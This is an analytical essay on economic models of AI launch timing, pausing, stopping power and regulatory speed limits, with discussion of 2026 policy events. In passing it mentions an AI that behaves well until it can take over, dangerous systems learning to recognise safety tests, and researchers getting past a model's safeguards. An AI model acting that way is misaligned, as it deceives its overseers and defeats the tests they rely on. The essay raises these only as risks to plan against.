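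A high legacy has the opposite effect if retreating would help little. The planner then enjoys the benefits while they last, as in the fishery that may collapse however little people catch. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. In their version of Kemp's cake, the cake is the amount of carbon emissions the climate can take. If retreating would help little and the legacy is above a critical level, the best plan is to emit without limit, which makes the catastrophe certain.

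The fatalistic case can include extinction. Suppose crossing the threshold makes extinction unavoidable, but it comes 20 years later on average, and people enjoy welfare of 2 + s every year until then. At a discount rate of 2 percent, crossing the threshold destroys only about 71 percent of the value of the future, because people enjoy the rest before extinction. A planner who starts at 0 then jumps to 6 instead of 4, which raises the chance of eventual extinction from 40 to 60 percent.

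A society already at capability level 4 should stop at 5.2 if it reached 4 long ago and has seen nothing go wrong. If it reached 4 yesterday, it should go on to 6, although it has much less reason to think it is safe. A planner who was more than 80 percent sure that the threshold lay below 4 would go all the way to 10. These answers follow from the assumptions, but they depend on discounting the end of humanity because it is decades away, and on having no way to stop it. A small chance of averting a pending catastrophe by retreating could be worth more than the extra capability.

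Liski and Salanié suggest that beliefs about the legacy might help explain why similar Nordic countries responded so differently to Covid-19. Sweden's state epidemiologist thought the virus was essentially uncontainable, while Finland and Norway acted as though early lockdowns could still work. People may disagree about AI for the same reason. Someone who thinks a dangerous system is already inevitable could want the opposite policy from someone with the same values who thinks the threshold is still ahead.

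### How far AI fits the model

In the threshold model, a safe record covers only the levels society has already reached. It may help in deciding which existing AI systems to keep using, but can't by itself justify building a more capable one.

A delay between triggering a catastrophe and seeing it weakens even that record. If that delay averages five years, the catastrophe has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing before a successor arrives six months later. An AI that behaved well until it had enough power to take over would produce this kind of delay.

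Capability also has several dimensions. A model may be much better than its predecessor at writing software and no better at biology or persuasion. If one system has proved safe with strong hacking skills and weak planning, and another with strong planning and weak hacking skills, a system strong in both could still be unsafe. Past experience covers only systems that are no more capable than a single tested system in any dimension that matters, so it does not cover a new model that improves on everything.

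The threshold depends on the setting as well as the system. The break-ins of 2026 followed a configuration error, not a jump in capability. A level of capability that is safe in a closed test may be above the threshold once the same model has internet access, money or a million copies of itself.

Developers can't choose the size of their steps exactly, because they don't know how capable a model will be until they have trained it. In the example without warnings, this uncertainty has little effect. If a planner aims for 4 but may land anywhere between 2 and 6, expected welfare falls only from 3.6 to 3.47. With warnings, sudden jumps do much more harm, because a developer can go straight from a system that shows no sign of danger to one past the threshold. The case for advancing gradually therefore depends on how well people can detect the warning signs. If models become harder to monitor,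 q falls, and developers may need both to take smaller steps and to stop earlier to keep the same level of safety.

Finally, the threshold can change. Geology fixes an aquifer's critical level, but better safeguards could make a more capable AI safe to use. Suppose a society has reached level 4 safely, and engineers then raise the unknown threshold by 1 unit. The society can now move to level 5 without risk, and it should stop there. Without better safeguards, even forty years at level 4 without harm would not have justified that step.

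## Waiting that lowers the risk: safety progress and the best launch date

Better safeguards give a society a reason to wait even when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose Jones's planner knows that the hazard of AI is 2 percent a year, and therefore never uses it. If engineers halved the hazard, the planner would use the AI for 40 years, and welfare would rise from 6 to 6.70. Economists can therefore study safety progress without any uncertainty about the size of the danger. In most models of the best date to launch advanced AI, the danger falls at a known rate, and the best date is when a further fall is no longer worth waiting for.

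### A rule for when to launch

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) applies Nick Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk (*Superintelligence*, 2014) to the launch of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. Delaying the launch gives researchers time to reduce the step risk of the launch itself, but it also exposes people for longer to state risks such as asteroid strikes.

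Let p be the chance that a launch would kill everyone, which starts at p₀ and falls at a rate k, and let m be the yearly chance of dying from other causes before the launch. If all that matters is reaching a safe launch, the value of launching after t years is the chance of surviving the wait multiplied by the chance of surviving the launch:

e^(−mt) · (1 − p₀e^(−kt)).

Another year of waiting raises the chance that the launch is safe by kp. It also carries a chance m of dying before a launch that would have been safe with probability 1 − p, which is a loss of m(1 − p). The gain and the loss are equal when

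p = m/(m + k).

The planner launches as soon as the risk falls to this level. The table shows the result if m is 1 percent and a launch today would carry a 30 percent risk.

| Yearly fall in launch risk, k | Risk at which to launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | None |
| 3% | 25% | 6 years |
| 7% | 12.5% | 12.5 years |
| 10% | 9% | 12 years |
| 50% | 2% | 5.5 years |

The wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. At 2 percent a year, safety improves too slowly to make up for the deaths during the delay. At 50 percent, the planner waits for a much lower risk, but engineers reach it within six years. At rates in between, the planner still wants a large reduction in risk, and achieving it takes a long time.

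Damon Binder published a model of this kind in 2021, as Bostrom recounts in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). In it, m is the chance that humanity dies out from some other cause. If m is 0.1 percent and the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should launch once the risk is down to about 1 percent. A government that fears for its own survival might put m at 1 percent and would then launch at a risk of 9 percent.

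If safety progress stops, k is zero and m/(m + k) equals 1, so under this rule the planner launches however dangerous the AI is. This is because, in the model, humanity is certain to die out eventually without the AI, and the years before then have no value. A planner who valued those years might never launch.

Nobody has measured k. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence launched in 2022 would have carried a 50 percent risk, and that each year of research removes about 1 percentage point. Progress may slow as researchers use up the easiest ideas, or speed up as more people join the field and can study systems closer to a superintelligence. McAleese assumes that these effects roughly cancel and calls the estimates very uncertain.

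### A pause in Jones's model

Houlden makes Jones's first model more realistic by spreading the growth and the danger over time and letting the economy grow at 2 percent a year when the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, a hazard of 1 percent and AI growth of 10 percent, these changes shorten the best length of time to use the AI from 37 years to 15. People give up less by shutting down the AI when they will go on getting richer without it.

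Houlden then lets the planner pause for six months before using an AI that brings 30 percent growth. The pause lowers the hazard from 1 percent a year to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. Its effect on total welfare ranges from a loss of about 0.4 percent to a gain of 3.3 percent, depending on the other assumptions. Pausing is worthwhile only if the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the hazard to 0.9 percent.

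Houlden also looked for the best length of pause when each year of pausing lowers the hazard by 10 or 20 percent. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, but most favoured no pause. The coding error affected these results. The program had stopped at local optima, plans that beat similar plans but may not beat very different ones, so the results are not good evidence against pausing.

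The planner in Houlden's model knows both the hazard and how fast it will fall. Houlden says that uncertainty, which the model leaves out, is a further reason to pause, and that a pause will not make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research.

### Ordinary death as a cost of delay

Bostrom's 2026 paper is the most detailed study of launch dates so far. It counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

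The paper starts with a one-shot choice. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If AI gave everyone the mortality of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching now raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) · 1400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years of life, the cutoff would be 33 percent. Bostrom does not call a 97 percent risk acceptable. He told a critic that the figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy.

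The best date is a different matter. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, which is 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and let m₁ be the chance afterwards, which is 1/1400 or 0.07 percent. The planner who maximises life expectancy launches when

p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

This is nearly the same as the simple rule. The small term m₁ appears because the years before the launch now have value too. The table gives some of Bostrom's results. (The paper has 14.3 years in the top right cell, but its formula gives 31.4, as a reader pointed out.)

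| Yearly fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A planner who would accept a 97 percent risk if the choice were now or never would still wait more than nine years if the risk were 50 percent and falling by 10 percent a year. The highest risk a planner would accept in a now-or-never choice is therefore a poor guide to when to launch.

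Discounting the future makes the planner wait longer in this version, because it lowers the value of the distant centuries that a launch might add by more than it lowers the value of the next few decades, which a launch puts at risk. A discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If safety improves by only 1 percent a year, the same discount rate changes the planner's best choice from launching immediately at 50 percent risk to waiting 29 years.

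If life after the launch is also much better, a higher discount rate shortens the wait instead of lengthening it, because it penalises any delay in reaching the better life. When each year after the launch is worth twice as much, the best wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. But with 3 percent discounting and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the planner would not launch at a risk above 34 percent even if life afterwards were infinitely good. Bostrom also tries a utility function in which extra years of life gradually lose value, which raises the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4.

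Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. Most people have decades to live, so the true rate among people now alive is about 0.8 percent, and it will rise slowly as they age. With that rate, a planner who faces a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year should wait about ten years, instead of the eight months implied by the constant rate.

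People of different ages would also choose different launch dates. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is four months for someone with ten years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60 years left. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off would make the best date earlier, because sick, old and poor people tend to have less to lose and less time to wait.

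### Reaching the capability quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest after developers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then study the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors, and use it in their work.

In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and researchers reduce the launch risk by 5 percent a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The risk falls by 30 percent in the first 3.6 months after AGI, compared with 23 percent in the five years before it. If a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, the best pause after reaching AGI is about nine months. The best pause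 is 1.3 years if that risk is 50 percent, and five years if it is 95 percent.

If the planner can also speed up the first five years, it may be best to skip them. With an initial risk of 20 percent, the best plan is to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. AGI then launches about four and a half years earlier than without the speedup, at a risk of 10 percent instead of 9. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the initial risk is 80 percent or more, the planner gains nothing by hurrying.

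The assumed timetable largely determines how long these pauses last. Bostrom considers 56 combinations of scenario and initial risk, and in 44 of them some pause is best. In 32 of those 44, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed stages of progress ends. The results support pausing while safety research is unusually productive, but they can't show whether that period would last four months or four years.

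The advice to hurry also assumes that AGI is harmless until launch. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so a capable system may be dangerous before anyone deploys it. Bostrom does consider what happens if weaker AI makes the world more dangerous in the meantime. In a scenario where AGI already exists and a launch carries an 80 percent risk, the best pause is 6.3 years. It falls to 2.6 years if the death rate doubles during the pause, and rises to 18 years if a medical breakthrough cuts the death rate to the level expected after a safe launch.

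### Letting tests decide the date

In the models so far, waiting makes AI safer on a known schedule, so the planner could fix the launch date on the first day and would learn nothing later that could change it. Only one of Bostrom's models includes uncertainty that the planner resolves over time.

In that model, the launch risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the true risk, and developers run a test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The chance of failing the test equals the risk at the time. After each result, the planner updates by Bayes's rule and decides whether to launch or keep working.

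The first test comes about ten weeks after AGI exists if the risk falls at the fast initial rate. By then safety work alone has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. A pass lowers the planner's estimate to 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64 percent, so either result changes the estimate more than the ten weeks of safety work did.

Testing can delay the launch or bring it forward. In the scenario with AGI five years away, it delays the average launch from 1.3 to 3.2 years after AGI arrives and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, where AGI is available immediately and safety work stays productive for longer, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15 to 17 percent. The planner is still better off, because systems that pass no longer wait as long as systems that fail.

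The gain in expected utility is below 4 percent in every scenario. Bostrom attributes this partly to the assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive. In another respect the model is too optimistic about tests, because it assumes that a dangerous system never learns to recognise them. It also assumes that the planner knows in advance how productive safety research will be, which in reality might be one of the main things to find out.

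### Whose lives count

The main objection to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that it leaves out people not yet born. In comments on the forum version, Oliver Habryka argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a tiny chance of immortality. Jan Kulveit added that people alive today care about more than how long and how well they live, and that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

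Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete theory, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside others, so its implications are worth working out. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve present citizens than as if they serve all possible future people. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Bostrom pointed out that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He left the wish that the world should not end for a separate analysis, which he said he might never write.

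Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), calls the statement of limits in Bostrom's paper a "deniability clause", arguing that it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions while policymakers act on them. Häggström also objects that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can be useful regardless of who should make the decision.

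In the basic model, a planner who recalculates every year for the people then alive still launches on the original date. The rule is to launch when the risk falls to a set level, and each year of safety work brings the risk closer to that level. Another commenter had worried that the planner would never launch, because each new calculation would produce the same delay.

Others asked why the paper gives no probability that medicine will extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity research or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) would make a longer wait worthwhile. But he thinks longevity research has been slow and that few people want cryonics.

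Even a little concern for future generations makes the best launch date much later. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make the launch safer. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from 19 to 6 percent. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the best delay is at least 28 years in every case the reader considered.

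The table compares these results with the simple rule when that rule is applied to humanity's survival instead of individual lives. The last row uses an estimate that McAleese takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of extinction from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century.

| What the planner protects | Yearly hazard while waiting | Risk at launch | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
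| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months |
| People now alive, at the actual death rate | 0.8%, rising | 7% | 10 years |
| People now alive, who give up 10% of life expectancy | 2.5% | 6% | 11 years |
| Humanity, with a 0.1% background risk | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| Humanity, with natural risks only | 0.0001% | 0.001% | 94 years |

Ordinary deaths hardly affect the last two rows, because humanity survives them. Some people reject the calculation for this reason. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* disputes the usual argument for delay, which it describes as treating the cost to living people as negligible compared with the value of all future generations. One of Bostrom's defenders called it a "ghastly moral stance" to treat billions of living people as insignificant.

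The long delays also depend on safety research staying productive for decades. Suppose the planner in the fourth row finds after ten years that the launch risk, by then 7 percent, will fall by only 1 percent a year. Under the simple rule, the planner should then launch once the risk is down to 9 percent. The risk is already lower than that, so even a planner who cares only about humanity's survival should launch at once.

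## What waiting costs, and whether stopping stays possible

Waiting for information makes sense only if society survives the wait and can still choose at the end of it. The models so far mostly assume both. When they include a danger during the wait, it is usually natural, such as ageing or an asteroid. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the dangers of existing technology, such as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. A society stays exposed to these for as long as it stops advancing.

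### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. A society that stops for good at a level with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year has a 90 percent chance of surviving the next century, a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. It can last indefinitely only by moving on to levels where the hazard falls towards zero.

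Trammell and Aschenbrenner add up the danger level by level instead of year by year. Let δ(A) be the yearly hazard at technology level A, and v(A) the speed at which society passes through that level. Society spends 1/v(A) years there, so the cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, and so halves X. Faster progress may raise the hazard over the next few years, because dangerous levels arrive sooner, and still lower the total. If technology never becomes safe enough for X to be finite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary acceleration changes nothing.

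Growth can also make people more willing to pay for safety. Pollution often rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once its people can afford clean air, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In the December 2024 version of the paper, the technology level A equals the most society could consume. A planner consumes a share x of A and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is proportional to A^α · x^β. Because β is larger than α, a society that spent all its growth on safety would become safer.

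The planner gives up consumption until the last 1 percent is worth as much as the danger it adds. This happens where

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · V,

where C is consumption and V is the value of the future. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while V approaches a ceiling, so the hazard has to fall. At a γ of 1.5, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly, or not at all, and catastrophe is certain.

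In the paper's illustration, the hazard is 0.1 percent a year today, rises for about 25 years and then declines, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving for ever. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Halting all progress for ten years would lower it only slightly, by about 0.6 points. The halt would raise the chance of survival overall if it helped people reduce all later hazards by more than about 2.3 percent.

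### Danger from the speed itself

The argument so far covers only state risk. If the danger comes from advancing, the effect of slowing down depends on how the yearly hazard changes with speed, v. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make this hazard proportional to v^ζ. Since society spends 1/v years at each level, the risk from passing through a level is proportional to v^(ζ−1).

When ζ is 1, as Jones's models implicitly assume, speed has no effect on this risk. *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* includes a reader's comment on an early draft that illustrates this with Bostrom's image of technologies as balls drawn from an urn that may contain a fatal black one. Drawing faster only brings the same danger forward. When ζ is above 1, the hazard is convex in speed, so making several advances at once is more dangerous than making them one at a time. This could happen with AI if safety researchers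 had less time to examine each new system.

The table shows the chance of surviving until safety is reached when both kinds of danger are present. It assumes a state hazard of 0.1 percent a year, an extra 0.4 percent a year from advancing at today's speed, and safety after the amount of progress that would take a century at that speed.

| Speed of progress | ζ = ½ | ζ = 1 | ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
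| A quarter of today's | 30% | 45% | 61% |
| Half of today's | 47% | 55% | 67% |
| Today's | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Twice today's | 72% | 64% | 43% |

When ζ is 2, the safest speed is half of today's. Going slower than that adds more state risk than it removes step risk. According to a passage of the December 2025 version quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), convexity can limit how fast it is safest to grow, but some growth is still safer than none whenever existing technology is dangerous.

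The safest growth rate can be positive but still very low. In this example, the safest speed is the square root of the ratio of the state hazard to the extra hazard from advancing. If the state hazard were only 1 in 870,000 a year, an upper estimate for natural extinction that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, the safest speed would be about a sixtieth of today's, and the century of progress would take almost 6,000 years. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they write that the safest rate "may easily be high". Whether it is high depends on how dangerous existing technology is compared with the next steps.

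Safety policy can make acceleration less dangerous even when ζ is above 1, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new viruses, for example, protects against every laboratory in a city. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other precautions, such as safety equipment, have to be bought separately for each laboratory. Testing new AI models seems more like the safety equipment, since a safe result for one model may not apply to the next.

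### When faster progress raises the risk

The case for speed also weakens if safety improves with time rather than with wealth. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, the hazard is A · x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as 1/(1 + t)² however fast technology advances. The chance of surviving for ever is 14 percent if A grows as the square root of 1 + t, but zero if A grows as (1 + t)^1.5. Laws, treaties and some safety research may improve on a schedule of this kind, and rapid AI progress would then outpace them.

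Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result also applies only when every technology speeds up together, so it doesn't cover a pause in training the most capable AI systems while work on vaccines and AI safety continues. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a similar distinction between slowing science and directing effort towards goals other than speeding it up. If all the danger comes from making new advances and none from existing technology, the safest course in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model is to stop completely.

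A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objects that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and would peak very high with further growth. Suppose the hazard today is 0.01 percent a year and the route to safety carries a 50 percent risk. A society could stagnate for about 6,900 years before its cumulative risk reached 50 percent. It would still have to take the route eventually to survive forever, but spending a few centuries preparing would add comparatively little risk.

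The Kuznets curve also depends on good policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a planner who spends the right amount on safety, and Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could prevent such spending. Even *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, which criticizes the idea that standing still is safe, accepts that stasis is not always the more dangerous choice.

A background hazard, or state risk, gives Jones's planner a strong reason to hurry only if deciding would end it. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a year. If it continues whatever the planner decides, the longest worthwhile wait for a perfect answer falls only from 114 years to 109. If it ends as soon as the planner decides, perhaps because the decision settles a standoff between hostile countries, the longest worthwhile wait is about 33 years.

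### What the power to stop is worth

Even when waiting is safe, it is useless if nobody can act on what they learn. Suppose developers will run Jones's AI for 40 years unless the government stops them, and everyone learns the true hazard as soon as the developers begin. As before, the hazard is equally likely to be 1 or 2 percent a year. If the government can never stop the developers, welfare is 6.70 at 1 percent and 4.49 at 2 percent, or 5.60 on average. If it can always stop them, it does so when the hazard is 2 percent, and average welfare rises to 6.35.

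The information is therefore worth 0.75 to a government that can certainly act on it, slightly more than a permanent doubling of consumption. If a stop would work only with probability q, the information is worth

q · 0.75,

which is zero when q is zero, however good the evidence. A permanent ban would give welfare of 6, so allowing the developers to start is better than a ban only if q is above 53 percent.

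For a stop to work, someone has to find the evidence and convince the authorities, who need the legal power to order a stop and the practical means to enforce it. If each of these four conditions has an 80 percent chance of being met once the earlier ones have been met, q is only 41 percent, and the government should prefer the ban. Raising q by 10 percentage points is worth as much as a permanent 8 percent rise in consumption, so it can make sense to spend a lot on the ability to stop before there is any evidence that society will need it.

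### How the choice can close during a wait

A rival may launch first. Suppose that each year of waiting carries a 10 percent chance that another country launches the same AI and runs it for 40 years, whatever the danger. If Jones's planner could prevent this by launching first, the longest worthwhile wait would drop from 114 years to about five. If the rival would launch anyway, the threat would be no reason to hurry. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that US limits on releasing AI models threaten to hand Chinese competitors a victory, but that would affect extinction risk only if it changed how dangerous the systems are.

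Competition can also keep a company from pausing when it has promised to. Under the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

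A simple calculation supports part of this reasoning. If ten developers each contributed a tenth of a 2 percent hazard, a pause by one alone would lower it only to 1.8 percent, still too high for Jones's planner to accept. But all ten could reason the same way and carry on, even if each would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic's new policy includes commitments that apply when the company is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. By July, after four more revisions, the policy still had an appendix of such commitments. They keep stopping possible only if companies can check on each other.

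*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though they know that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Slow evidence was another reason for Anthropic's change. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that quick tests could no longer show that the risk of models helping to make biological weapons was low, but could not show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. The company took precautions in such cases, but found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to act.

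A pause can also make the next step larger. If developers stop training bigger models while factories keep making chips, developers may have enough computing power to advance very quickly once the pause ends. Suppose they make no progress for five years and then fit ten years of progress into the next five. The step risk is the same as without the pause if ζ is 1, but it doubles if ζ is 2, from 4 to 8 percent with the numbers used above. Safety work during the pause would then have to halve the danger just to bring the risk back to 4 percent. A sudden jump would also make developers more likely to miss any warning just below a catastrophe threshold. A pause that also limited the stock of chips, or the speed of progress afterwards, would avoid much of this problem.

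A ban may also outlast the reasons for it. Suppose a temporary ban would reveal the true hazard to Jones's planner almost at once, but the government might never lift it, even after good news. A planner who gives the two hazards equal odds should accept the ban unless the chance that it becomes permanent is above 90 percent, because launching without knowing the hazard gains so little. A planner who is 90 percent sure that the hazard is 1 percent should reject the ban if that chance is above 21 percent. Optimists about AI therefore have good reason to worry more about permanent bans, even if they value information as much as anyone else.

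### How the choice can close during use

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could stop a commercial AI model within hours. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June it received an order to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and both models returned on 1 July, though Mythos 5 was still limited to selected organisations.

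The government issued the order because Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method in more than 99 percent of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. The government could therefore shut off two products quickly, but it could not eliminate the ability that had worried it. The models' quick return also shows that a restriction need not become permanent, although this was an easy case because both the company and its customers wanted the models back.

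Other parts of the episode are less reassuring about q. Anthropic objected that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. An official who acts on weak evidence may find it harder to get support for the next stop. But the government's influence over releases seems to be growing. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the resulting arrangements as voluntary in name only.

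The June order worked because Anthropic's models run on computers that the company or its partners control. Such an order cannot recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, are free to download, because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can keep running it. If 1,000 organisations had copies and each had an independent 99.9 percent chance of obeying a recall, the chance that all of them obeyed would be 37 percent.

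Businesses already use models of this kind, including Airbnb, which has used Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. A business that has built its products around such a model might need a long time to replace it, even if it wanted to obey a recall. The value of q may be close to 1 for a danger that appears in one company's product and close to zero for a danger in a widely copied model.

Economic dependence can deter a government from stopping AI even when it has full power to do so. Jones assumes that people who switch AI off keep the consumption gains it has brought them. Suppose instead that consumption falls back to its starting level, because AI by then runs the farms, factories and hospitals. A planner with a discount rate of 2 percent who learns that the hazard is 2 percent a year will stop the AI if the discovery comes within the first 35 years of use. After that, the planner would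 lose more by giving up AI than the expected loss from extinction, and so keeps it running, although this makes extinction certain in the end. Dependence thus works against the Kuznets curve. Wealth makes people value safety more, but if the wealth comes from the dangerous technology, it also increases what they must give up to be safe.

A society may become dependent on AI without ever deciding to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a hypothesis by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which small harms from AI slowly weaken economic and political structures until some event causes an irreversible collapse. Each harm might be too small to justify stopping, even as together they reduce society's ability to stop.

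The people who would lose most from a stop may also be able to prevent it. AI companies and their investors would lose a lot immediately, while everyone else would gain only a slightly lower risk, so the companies have more reason to organise. When Anthropic objected to the recall of Fable 5, only three days after the launch, it described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. After ten years of use, many more businesses would have reason to object.

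If AI systems take over important decisions, people may lose the choice. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI whose values become fixed before anyone realises that growing consumption raises the risk of extinction. The AI might then underestimate that risk and never take the measures needed to reduce it, even if people later understood the problem.

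## Rules that adjust the speed of development as evidence arrives

A government that can stop AI also has to decide when to do so. In the models so far, planners recalculate after every piece of news. Regulators have a harder task because AI companies know more about the technology than regulators do and usually want to move faster than is best for society. Economists have designed several rules for this situation, and in 2026 employees and executives of AI companies proposed others.

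### Keeping dangerous sectors out until a set date

Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors where a disaster would do limited damage may adopt the new technology at any time and all other sectors must wait until a set date. If firms bear only part of the damage, and sectors differ only in how much damage they could do, some version of the sandbox is always better than no regulation. In general, a sandbox works best together with a tax, because the tax can delay adoption everywhere while the sandbox can change which sectors adopt first.

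In the slower-growth version of the 40-year rollout, firms in the more dangerous half of sectors would adopt the technology between about year 27 and year 30 without regulation, whereas the planner would have them adopt it between years 35 and 43. Banning adoption in those sectors until year 39 would bring each sector within about four years of the planner's date.

The regulator can choose that date on the first day because the only reassuring evidence in the model is time passing without a disaster, which accumulates predictably. If the disaster comes first, the banned sectors never adopt the technology. Real evidence arrives less regularly, so a date fixed in advance may turn out to be much too early or much too late.

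The word "sandbox" has a different meaning in some legislation. The SANDBOX Act, a bill in the US Congress, would relax existing rules for companies rather than restricting companies further. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* criticises the bill as a route to broad deregulation.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that works however the evidence arrives. In their 2026 model, a firm raises the level of a technology over a series of periods and can never lower it. The level might measure how widely the firm deploys the technology or how far the firm has developed it. The technology is either beneficial, so that a higher level is always better for society, or harmful, so that a higher level is always worse.

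People learn about a technology's risks both by raising its level and by letting time pass. Neither can always replace the other, because a side effect might appear only after the technology has been at a high level for several years.

The regulator works out how it would develop the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, and caps the firm's level of development according to that plan. In each period, the firm can add at most the gap between the current level and the cap, so the rule limits the speed of development. The cap rises after good news and doesn't change after bad news. The firm pays no tax below the cap and can go as slowly as it likes.

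Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about the speed limit. The first is that no other rule does better for society in the worst case, given that the regulator may not know what the firm will learn or how much risk the firm wants to take. The second is that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule with this worst-case guarantee that is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator would still want to follow it later.

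To illustrate the guarantee, suppose each unit of the technology brings society a gain of 1 if it is beneficial and a loss of 2 if it is harmful. The firm keeps the whole gain but bears only half the loss. If both ignore what they may learn later, the regulator wants to expand when the probability of harm is below one in three, and the firm when it is below one in two.

The regulator and the firm both start with a 30 percent estimate of the probability of harm. A bad result on a public safety test doubles the odds, raising the probability to 46 percent, and only the cap stops the firm from expanding. If the firm privately runs another test of the same quality and that also turns out badly, its estimate rises to 63 percent. It would then stop even without a cap, and the regulator would agree if it had seen the result.

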